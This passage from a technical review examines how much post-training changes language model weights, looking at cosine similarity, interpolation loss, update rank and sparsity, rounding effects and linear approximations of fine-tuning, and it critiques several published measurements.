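To test whether two unrelated models could look this similar just because they share an architecture, Wang shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with their connections. The block still computed exactly the same function, but its cosine similarity with the instruct version fell from almost 1 to 0.002. A high cosine similarity therefore means that the units have kept their positions and most of their connections, but a low one is harder to interpret because shuffling alone can produce it.

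Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with a measure that shuffling and uniform rescaling leave unchanged. They measured how strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and compared the overall distribution of these strengths between models. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, a post-trained version of it, had nearly identical distributions, while Llama 2's was clearly different. But very different matrices can have the same distribution, so this is weaker evidence that two models' weights are close than a high cosine similarity would be.

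Wang suggests that the Llama 3.2 models moved further because they had more reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that Mistral moved little because it had mostly supervised fine-tuning. Measurements of separate training stages suggest the opposite. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the relative change in the weights at each stage of post-training for Olmo 3 7B. This open model has two post-trained versions, Instruct for ordinary conversation and Think for long reasoning.

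| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.150 |
| Training on preference pairs | 0.00088 | 0.00038 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.00108 | 0.00081 |

In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights at least 150 times as far as either of the other stages. When the developers skipped it and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the change was again only 0.0006 to 0.0015. Nearly all of the distance in Olmo 3 therefore comes from imitating example responses, though the recipe for Llama 3.2 may have been different.

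The last 100,000 of the 1.4 million steps in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage moved the weights by 0.156. Supervised fine-tuning moved them about as far. The preference stage of the Instruct version moved them a thirtieth as far as the last 814 pretraining steps did.

Wang also compared distance with the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The three models that moved least gained nothing or lost less than two points, while Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained between five and nine. The correlation over all eight models was 0.82. The models that gained most are also small and differ from the others in their data and training recipes, so distance may not have caused the gains. MMLU also doesn't measure most of what post-training is meant to improve, such as following instructions.

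### Along the path from base to assistant

Wang next ran interpolation tests on four models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one version, Wang moved a single block from its instruct weights to its base weights, a tenth of the way at a time, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In another, Wang moved all the blocks together. At each step, Wang measured the loss in nats (the unit of negative natural log probability) on about 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

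The loss changed little along the paths. Moving a single block never raised it by more than 0.0062 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by at most 0.6%. When all the blocks moved together, the loss fell steadily and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower at the base model's end. This is unsurprising, because the base model was trained only to predict text of this kind.

This is good evidence that the two versions of each model share a low-loss region for ordinary text. But a test on Wikipedia text doesn't measure how well the mixtures would answer questions or refuse harmful requests. The assistant's behaviour must disappear somewhere along the path, and this test wouldn't detect it.

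The result was different for Llama-3.2-1B, the model that moved furthest. Most of its blocks could be reset to their base weights without harm, but resetting the first raised the loss by 0.15 nats and resetting the last raised it by 2.76. Resetting all the blocks raised the loss from 3.22 to 5.91 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 370.

The end of this path cannot have been the intact base model, because no working base model predicts text that badly. Wang most likely moved only the blocks and kept the instruct version's embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and its output layer. If so, the rise means that the base model's blocks no longer fit the instruct version's input and output layers. It doesn't establish a barrier between the two complete models, because testing for one would require moving every weight. This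 makes the flat results for the other four stronger, since their parts remained interchangeable.

Chen and colleagues found that the region where random weight changes leave benchmark scores intact grows with model size and hardly exists in a half-billion-parameter model. That would be consistent with a one-billion-parameter model failing, although Qwen2.5-1.5B passed and is only slightly larger.

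### Models that moved further

Developers sometimes continue pretraining on a specialised corpus. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 base models and had much more training on code and mathematics. Wang compared four of these models with their bases and found cosines of 0.52 to 0.75, far below those of any instruct version in the table.

The relative changes that Wang reports for these models are inconsistent. The text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.47, but the table lists 0.831 for the 7-billion-parameter Coder model. That model's cosine of 0.637 implies a relative change of about 0.85 if the length of the weights stayed the same, so the table value is probably correct. The other three values are roughly half of what their cosines imply. For example, the smallest Coder model's cosine of 0.704 implies 0.77, but Wang reports 0.358.

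Wang probably calculated these three with a different formula, which divides by the summed lengths of both sets of weights and so gives about half the usual result. Wang mentions a "symmetric" version of the ratio in another experiment, where the numbers are halved in the same way. If these three were also halved, the weights of all four models moved by about 0.7 to 1 times their original length.

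In the interpolation test, returning all the blocks to their base weights raised the loss by 6.7 nats for the smallest Coder model and 7.8 nats for the Math model of the same size. Both paths have the same flaw as the one for Llama-3.2-1B. They end at the blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Returning the instruct version to those same blocks slightly lowered its loss, so the blocks themselves are sound, but they no longer work between the Coder or Math model's input and output layers. After continued pretraining, these models' parts are clearly no longer interchangeable with the base model's, but whether a barrier separates the complete models remains untested.

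Wang concludes that standard post-training keeps a model's weights close to those of the base model and that continued pretraining does not. Wang's figures for older models make this distinction less clear. The instruct version of Gemma-1-2B, released in early 2024, moved by 0.610, while its successor moved by 0.049. Mistral's first 7B model moved by 0.140, more than twenty times as far as the version in the table. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, moved by only 0.052. The distance evidently depends on the post-training recipe, and at least one developer's recipe moved the weights almost as far as continued pretraining did.

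### A trap or a small training budget

The networks of 2010 seemed to stay near their starting weights through long training, whereas language models stay near their base after comparatively short training at low learning rates. The preference stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, took 2,955 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.0000025. When developers train for much longer, as with the Coder and Math models, the weights move away from the base.

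Erhan and colleagues thought that the loss surface trapped the weights in a basin. In language models, the weights may instead stay close to their pretrained values because training stops before they have moved far. Shiromani's experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B support this. Supervised fine-tuning for 600 steps changed the weights by 0.0013 at the lowest of three learning rates, 0.006 at ten times that rate and 0.037 at a hundred times that rate. In a run of 10,000 steps at the middle rate, the change reached 0.017 and was still growing.

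*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also found that longer fine-tuning moves weights further. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared the weights after 2 passes through the data with those after 32. The extra passes moved a small share of the weights far from their base values. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between models fine-tuned from the same base grew with the length of training. It stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models, but these models were trained with low-rank adapters, which restrict how the weights can move.

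The choice of optimiser may explain part of the contrast with 2010. In plain gradient descent, small errors lead to small steps. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. As Shiromani notes, each step then changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient. Small errors alone would therefore not keep a language model's weights close to their pretrained values.

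Rounding can reduce how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Many fine-tuning programs store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and an update too small for the format disappears. At the lowest learning rate, 99% of the weights in Shiromani's model never changed when stored this way. When the program kept a more precise copy of the weights, the same recipe moved them up to 14 times as far.

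The number of steps and the learning rate don't fully explain how far the weights move, though. Between step 600 and step 10,000 of Shiromani's long run, the number of steps grew about 17-fold, but the distance from the starting weights grew less than threefold. If every step had gone in a random direction, the distance would have grown about fourfold, so later steps must have partly undone earlier ones. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning on two families of models produced most of its weight change in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps, and then the change levelled off. The shape of the loss surface might explain this, but so might a reward signal that fades as the model gets more answers right. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps on equally large datasets. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by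 0.0035 in one model and 0.0094 in another, and reinforcement learning changed them substantially less.

The two explanations can also both be true, for different directions in weight space. Shiromani describes late pretraining as noisy gradient descent in a bowl-shaped loss. After w steps with learning rate η and batch size B, the expected squared distance is

E‖Δ‖² = (η/B) Σ_k (1 − e^(−ηwλ_k))

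where λ_k is the curvature of the bowl in direction k. Each direction can contribute at most η/B. If ηλ_k is 0.01, the contribution reaches 63% of that limit after 100 steps, but if ηλ_k is 0.000001, it takes a million. The weights soon stop spreading in steep directions, while in nearly flat ones they could go on drifting throughout any normal fine-tuning run. The formula is only approximate even for pretraining, where the measured distance grew more slowly than the simplest version of the model predicts, and fine-tuning adds a steady pull towards the new data.

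To separate the explanations, researchers could borrow the control that Frankle and colleagues used. They would fine-tune copies of a base model for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps at several learning rates, with high-precision weights and enough fresh data that no copy memorises its examples. They would then measure each copy's distance from the base model and interpolate all its weights back to it, including the embeddings and the output layer. If the weights are trapped, the distance should level off and the loss along the path should stay flat. If the weights stay close only because fine-tuning is short, the distance should keep growing until a loss barrier appears. Repeating the runs from earlier pretraining checkpoints, with the same number of fine-tuning steps, would show whether pretraining creates the trap.

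In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, from 1%, 10% and 100% of the way through pretraining. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on the same examples in the same order, but changed the weights of one copy very slightly during fine-tuning. If longer pretraining locks a model more firmly into a basin, the copies from the last checkpoint should have had the smallest barriers between them, but on two of the five language tasks they had the largest. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a larger and more modern model, less stable when the group fine-tuned it on school mathematics.

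These results are evidence against a general lock-in and against the common view, repeated in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), that fine-tuning typically stays in the pretrained model's basin. They concern barriers between two fine-tuned copies, so they don't show whether there was a barrier between either copy and the base model. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two fine-tuned language models was of little or no use in predicting the height of the barrier between them, although in small image networks distance and barrier height rose together.

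## The shape of the weight change: rank, sparsity and comparison with noise

The relative weight change reduces an update of billions of weights to one number, so two updates of the same length can have very different shapes. An update may change a few weights a lot or all of them slightly, and it may act on a handful of input patterns or on thousands. If alignment only teaches a model which format to use, one might expect it to change the weights in a small, orderly way, and several groups have looked for such a pattern.

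### Singular values and rank

A weight matrix W turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. The singular value σ is the strength of the response, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, as are the output patterns. The rank of the matrix is the number of parts with nonzero σ.

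The update ΔW, which is the fine-tuned matrix minus the pretrained one, is also a matrix and has singular values of its own. Hardly any of them is ever exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures of rank. Two of these are

threshold count = number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Suppose an update has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. All of them exceed 1% of the largest, so the threshold count is 100, which is full rank. The stable rank is (100 + 99) / 100 = 1.99, or about 2% of the maximum. The two measures differ because the update acts in every direction, but about half of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values) is in one of them.

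A third measure, the effective rank, is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ is each singular value's share of the total. It is 88 for the same update, so it behaves much more like a count of singular values than like the stable rank.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Even a square matrix of random numbers has a stable rank of only about a quarter of the maximum. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, therefore compared each measure with its value for a random matrix of the same shape.

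### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. These runs all used the same number of training tokens and the same optimiser settings. Altaf then trained the Qwen instruction model on 10,000 preference pairs. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

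The table gives the results for Qwen as percentages of the maximum rank.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 81.6% | 9.7% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 81.0% | 9.3% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Update from scrambled text | 94.1% | 74.5% | 4.2% |
| Update from preference pairs | 96.6% | 81.0% | 5.3% |
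| Update from half-swapped pairs | 96.7% | 81.1% | 5.5% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 17.8% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 92.8% | 43.6% |

By the threshold count, the instruction update looks almost like noise, and Altaf at first concluded that it was. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. If it includes only singular values at least a tenth as large as the largest, the count for the instruction update is 18% below that for noise instead of 2%.

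Fine-tuning updates therefore have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, but so do updates that have nothing to do with alignment. Training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave practically the same stable rank. On SmolLM2 the stable rank ranged from 2.0% for Wikipedia to 3.4% for code, with instructions in between at 2.5%. Scrambled text, which can teach a model little beyond how common each word is, gave the most concentrated update on both models, and Altaf has no explanation for this.

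The preference runs are the more informative comparison, because the model learned something in only one of them. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and the control 51%. Their updates had the same size and nearly the same shape. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as those of two runs on real preferences (0.28), while unrelated directions would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. Almost nothing in the measured update came from the preferences themselves, although the control was imperfect because half of its pairs kept their correct labels, and Altaf ran it on only one small model that learned the preferences weakly.

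Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. A mismatched pair also turned up. The main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base model is not the parent of the published supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.00. Stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake, because it is 7.7% of the maximum for the difference between these unrelated models and 8.0% for the true update.

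### An unchanged rank and a ruined model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, used rank to argue that post-training is superficial. They measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices, not of the updates, and found that post-training hardly changed it. Altaf repeated the measurement on two of their model pairs and got the same result, with changes of 0.13% for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% for Qwen3-8B.

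One reason to expect this is that adding ΔW to W cannot change any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. If the update is small, the large singular values of W stay about the same, however much the model's behaviour changes. Small singular values can still change more in proportion to their size, so Altaf tested this directly by adding random updates of the same size as the real ones. Across seven pairs of base and instruct models, neither kind of update changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%.

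For Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 59.5% |
| Base plus random update, two draws | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base plus update with the real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Base plus real update, which is the instruct model | 0.13% | 64.5% |

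A barely changed effective rank therefore doesn't show whether the model is a working assistant or wrecked. The third row has implications beyond the dispute with Wu and colleagues. Its update differs from the real one only in its singular vectors. The singular values are exactly the same, so the two updates have identical threshold counts, effective ranks and stable ranks. A measure computed from an update's singular values alone therefore cannot be used to tell which of the two produces the assistant.

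The damage test covers one model and one task, and it doesn't show that post-training is deep. But real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones did, so they are not arbitrary, though measuring the real updates alone would not have shown this.

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. If an update has effective rank k, their method keeps its k strongest directions and shrinks the rest to a fifth of their strength. The effective rank of the Qwen3-0.6B update is close to that of noise, so the edit leaves 98.9% of the update's energy unchanged. Altaf found that the edit had no measurable effect on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of about 5 points. Altaf's gain was under 1 point, with an uncertainty of about 3 points and a somewhat different test set-up. Shrinking the whole update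 by about a quarter did raise the GSM8K score, from 62.3% to 65.8%.

### Few weights changed, or few changes stored

Another possible sign of a superficial change is that most weights stay exactly the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. The weights that did change were spread over nearly all the matrices. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

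They then retrained two models from the same starting points, freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. The retrained models did as well as those from the first run or better. One scored 72.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 69.8%. In the two models, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights matched those of the first run to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001.

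The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the learning rate used, 0.0000005, Adam would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.0001. Many weights of the untrained starting model might therefore have passed the same test.

The main count of unchanged weights has a similar problem, because Mukherjee and colleagues treated any change below 0.00001 as no change. For one Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning, lowering this tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5%. The choice of tolerance matters less for most of the other models they list.

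Rounding is a bigger difficulty, because most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears. A weight of 0.016, for instance, has to change by about 0.00006 before the stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, this takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

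In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured how weights changed at each step of reinforcement learning in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. The training program accumulated small updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights, but the model computed its answers with the values rounded to 16 bits.

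When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit weights in *RL's Razor*, performance was identical and almost no weights remained unchanged. However, according to *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), reinforcement learning at low learning rates takes more iterations to reach the same reward in bfloat16 than in a 16-bit format with finer spacing, because small updates are lost to rounding and the weights stay at their old values.

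Rounding can also inflate rank, because rounding errors scattered over a matrix add many tiny singular values, which count toward the rank. This may affect the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, who report that the updates from reinforcement learning have 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank and conclude that a small set of weights spans almost the whole space. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 52% of the weights were exactly unchanged and that only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than simulated rounding error.

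### Does reinforcement learning choose its weights?

The contrast between training methods remains after accounting for rounding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted unchanged weights again, using a tolerance that grows with the size of the weight to suit bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%.

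Zhu and colleagues think that rounding only makes visible a deeper pattern, in which the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, whatever the data. They compared which weights had changed in five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point. In one block, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two models changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% by chance. They then rotated or rearranged some layers of another model without changing its function, and trained it again. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance.

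Rounding alone could produce much of this. Small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily than large ones, and models trained from the same starting point begin with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues find that the changes fall on small weights more often than chance. Rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small, and rearranging it puts them in different places, so the overlap should fall to chance under either explanation. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit weights, and looking at which weights moved furthest instead of which changed at all, would distinguish the two explanations.

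Mukherjee and colleagues instead argue that updates are sparse when a model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, had little effect on sparsity. If they are right, the number of unchanged weights depends less on the training method than on how probable the text already is under the model. This would also be compatible with the rounding explanation if familiar text produces smaller or less consistent updates.

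### Preserved strengths and directions

Other researchers decompose the pretrained matrix into parts and study whether fine-tuning changes their strengths, σ, or rotates their input and output patterns, v and u. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the strengths and patterns of the strongest parts nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably more.

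The size of the update explains at least some of that. For the k strongest parts taken together, the angle θ by which fine-tuning can turn their patterns satisfies

sin θ ≤ (largest singular value of ΔW) / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

where σ_k and σ_{k+1} are singular values of the pretrained matrix. A small enough update cannot turn the leading patterns far if there is a clear gap below them, and reinforcement learning usually makes much smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues matched two of their models on mathematics scores, but not on the size of the update.

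Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, also found that the leading patterns stayed stable in language and image models, mainly because the updates were small. Some updates were as large as the pretrained weights in the leading direction but still preserved it because they pointed the same way. To test whether the stable patterns matter, the group took BERT models fine-tuned on two language tasks and replaced the leading patterns with the pretrained ones, keeping the fine-tuned strengths. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas putting random patterns in the same places clearly lowered it. This is better evidence of reuse than similarity alone, because it shows that the fine-tuned model works with the pretrained patterns.

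Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, ran a comparable test on larger models and asked which part of an update produces the gains from post-training. They wrote each update in terms of the pretrained patterns:

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

U₀ and V₀ contain the output and input patterns of the pretrained matrix. The diagonal entries of P change the strengths of existing connections between these patterns, and the other entries connect an existing input pattern to a different existing output pattern. If the matrix is not square, some of the update may lie outside P, involving input patterns that the pretrained matrix mapped to zero or output patterns it never produced.

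In 12 post-training sequences, the singular values hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.9999. Qi and colleagues then removed the diagonal part from 25 updates that had improved scores on mathematics tests. In 24 cases, the model scored within 4.3 points of the full version. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. It kept reconsidering its answers without finishing, writing "Wait" about 172 times per answer instead of 46.

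The result for the 24 cases is limited evidence, because the diagonal part was usually about 1% of the update's energy or less, and removing a random part of the same size also did little harm. The diagonal part was large enough for a useful comparison in only one of those cases. Removing it there lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2, which suggests that the changes in strength were less important than the rest of the update.

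Qi and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly reorganises how a model uses its pretrained structure, and that part of this reorganisation falls outside the old patterns. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that the useful part of reinforcement learning updates lies largely within the space those patterns span. The two results may be compatible, because in many of the reinforcement learning runs that Qi and colleagues studied, either the part inside the old patterns or the part outside was enough alone to recover most of the gain.

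Fine-tuning does not always preserve a matrix's strongest directions. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, fine-tuned models pretrained on satellite images for tasks such as mapping crops. They measured how much the 32 strongest directions of each matrix before fine-tuning overlapped with the 32 strongest afterwards. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the average was about 0.55, compared with close to 1 for models of ordinary photographs on their own benchmarks. Random updates of the same size disturbed these directions far less, so the size of the change does not by itself explain the reorganisation. The overlap also depended on the pretrained model. On one crop-mapping task, it was 0.40 for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and 0.91 for its successor, DINOv3.

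### Reading depth from weights

A measure of how deeply fine-tuning changes a model should at least predict what the model forgets, and weight statistics do this less well than a measure of change in the model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small image network on digits and clothing, fine-tuned it in many ways to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task explained 96%. In their language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

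Weight statistics are useful for simpler checks. Cosine similarity can expose a wrongly identified parent model, a comparison with noise can show that an update has structure, and a count of identical values can show that rounding has erased part of the training. But these statistics can't establish whether a change is superficial. Preference training gave Altaf's model almost the same update whether or not there was a preference to learn, and an update with the original singular values but random directions destroyed a model that the original update had improved. Judging the depth of a change requires knowing what the model computes along the directions that changed, which can't be determined from singular values alone.

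## Theory: why a small weight change can alter behaviour a great deal

Altaf found that a real update improved a model, while random updates of the same size ruined it. Arithmetic on a single unit shows why the direction of a change can matter more than its size.

### A single unit

Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each about 1 or −1, and a weight vector of length 1, with each weight about 0.01 in size. If the signs of the weights and inputs are unrelated, the products of weights and inputs mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 in size.

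Now move the weights by 1% of their length, or about 0.0001 per weight. If every weight moves in the direction of its input's sign, all the shifts add up. If the weights move at random, the shifts mostly cancel:

aligned change: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

random change: √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

The aligned change shifts the output by as much as the output's typical size, which is 100 times the shift from the random change. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the width of the layer.

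Gradient descent makes aligned changes because the gradient of the unit's output with respect to its weights is the input. A step on one example therefore moves the weights along that example's input. For an unrelated input, the same step acts like a random change and shifts the output by only about 0.01.

The inputs inside a language model are far from unrelated, however. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained low-rank adapters on 18 language models and split what each adapter adds into a part that is the same for all inputs and a part that varies:

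ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Here z(x) is the input to the weight matrix for text x, and μ is the average of z(x) over many texts. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part, μ, accounted for 89% of the energy. A small update aligned with μ can therefore shift the matrix's output in the same direction for nearly every text.

Even adapters with random weights shifted the model's internal states in similar directions for different inputs, so training is not the main reason for this uniformity. The shifts had an average cosine of 0.84 to their mean, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. Training did affect the direction of the average shift. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a single constant vector per layer, and its cosine with the average shift was 0.64 for trained adapters and 0.06 for random ones.

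A random weight change is an inefficient way to produce any particular effect, but it can still do a lot of damage because it disturbs every unit in every layer for every input. If each of 30 layers added an independent error of 5% of its signal, the total error would be about √30 × 5%, or 27%, and more if later layers amplified it. Longer answers are more likely to fail. If the disturbance caused a fatal mistake at 1% of tokens, only about 5% of 300-token solutions would avoid one.

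*Neural Thickets* (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that some of the altered models did better on reasoning tasks. The share that improved grew with model size. But finding a helpful change this way takes many random draws and a test to choose among them, whereas a gradient gives a useful direction at once.

### The linear approximation

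For a whole network, the counterpart of the single-unit calculation is

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · Δ

where f is one of the network's outputs, such as the score of a possible answer, and ∇f(θ) is its gradient. The last term equals ‖∇f‖ × ‖Δ‖ × the cosine of the angle between them. Relative weight change measures only ‖Δ‖. A short step can still have a large effect if the output responds strongly to the weights or the step is well aligned with the gradient.

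If the approximation holds throughout fine-tuning, one can calculate how training on one example affects another. A gradient step on example x′ changes the output for x by about

−η χ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where η is the learning rate and χ measures how the loss on x′ responds to its output. The dot product of the two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel, and it works as a measure of similarity between inputs. If the gradients also stay the same during training, fine-tuning only finds the best weighted sum of fixed features, one for each weight. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to rich training, in which the features themselves change.

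Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this account on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. A kernel computed from the pretrained weights did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and on 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also behaved roughly as the linear account predicts. With 16 examples per label, the kernel reached 88.3% on one sentiment task and fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning reached 80.3%.

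How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. Adding "It was ___" after a review, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers, turns classification into the gap-filling that the model was pretrained to do. For classifying questions by type, the prompt was only a colon. On tasks where the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning with such a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind without one.

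This agrees with Malladi and colleagues' theorem for infinitely wide networks. If the pretrained model can already nearly solve the prompted task, fine-tuning is linear and the model's features stay fixed. The theorem assumes that the task requires little adaptation, so it can't show that fine-tuning in general requires little adaptation.

The thresholds in the experiments were also lenient. The linear model passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the features counted as fixed if the kernel's entries changed by less than twice their size on average. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

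### Tests on newer and larger models

*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked the linear approximation on Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion parameters, using adapters trained for text classification. In the three Llama 3 models measured, training moved the adapters by less than 0.2% of the length of the pretrained weights. The approximation differed from the fine-tuned outputs by less than 1%, or less than 3% when the base model's weights were compressed.

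These errors are relative to the whole output, not to the change made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes an output by 2%, an error of 1% is half of that change. The approximation was still accurate enough for its practical purpose, because it predicted the loss after fine-tuning to within 5% with about a hundredth of the computation.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models with their linear approximations. They added a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², that pulls the trained weights towards their starting values θ₀. On a sentiment task with the strongest penalty, the weights moved 0.29 units and the KL divergence between the model and its linear approximation was 0.32. With no penalty, the weights moved 2.52 units and the divergence was 0.54.

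If 0.54 is an average per sentence, it is roughly the divergence between a prediction made with 97% confidence and one made with 50%, so ordinary fine-tuning was not close to linear here. The trend was uneven, since the divergence was slightly higher with a weak penalty than with none. A moderate penalty did not reduce accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can stay close to linear but does not do so by itself.

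Single training steps are easier to approximate than whole runs. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the gradient predicts the change in loss at each step well in most post-training settings, with larger errors in preference training that stores weights at high precision. But training recalculates the gradient at every step, so a whole run can be far from linear even if each step is nearly linear.

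"Linear" can also describe the path of the weights over time. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most weights move at a nearly steady rate during reinforcement learning. A straight line typically explained about 80% of the variation in a weight's value, compared with about 40% in supervised fine-tuning. These results don't show whether the outputs respond linearly to the weights.

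The evidence on whether features stay fixed is mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel of a language model changed in size during fine-tuning but kept its pattern, with a cosine above 0.99, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing features. However, if the gradients for all inputs shared a large common part, the cosine could be this high even if the rest of the gradients changed.

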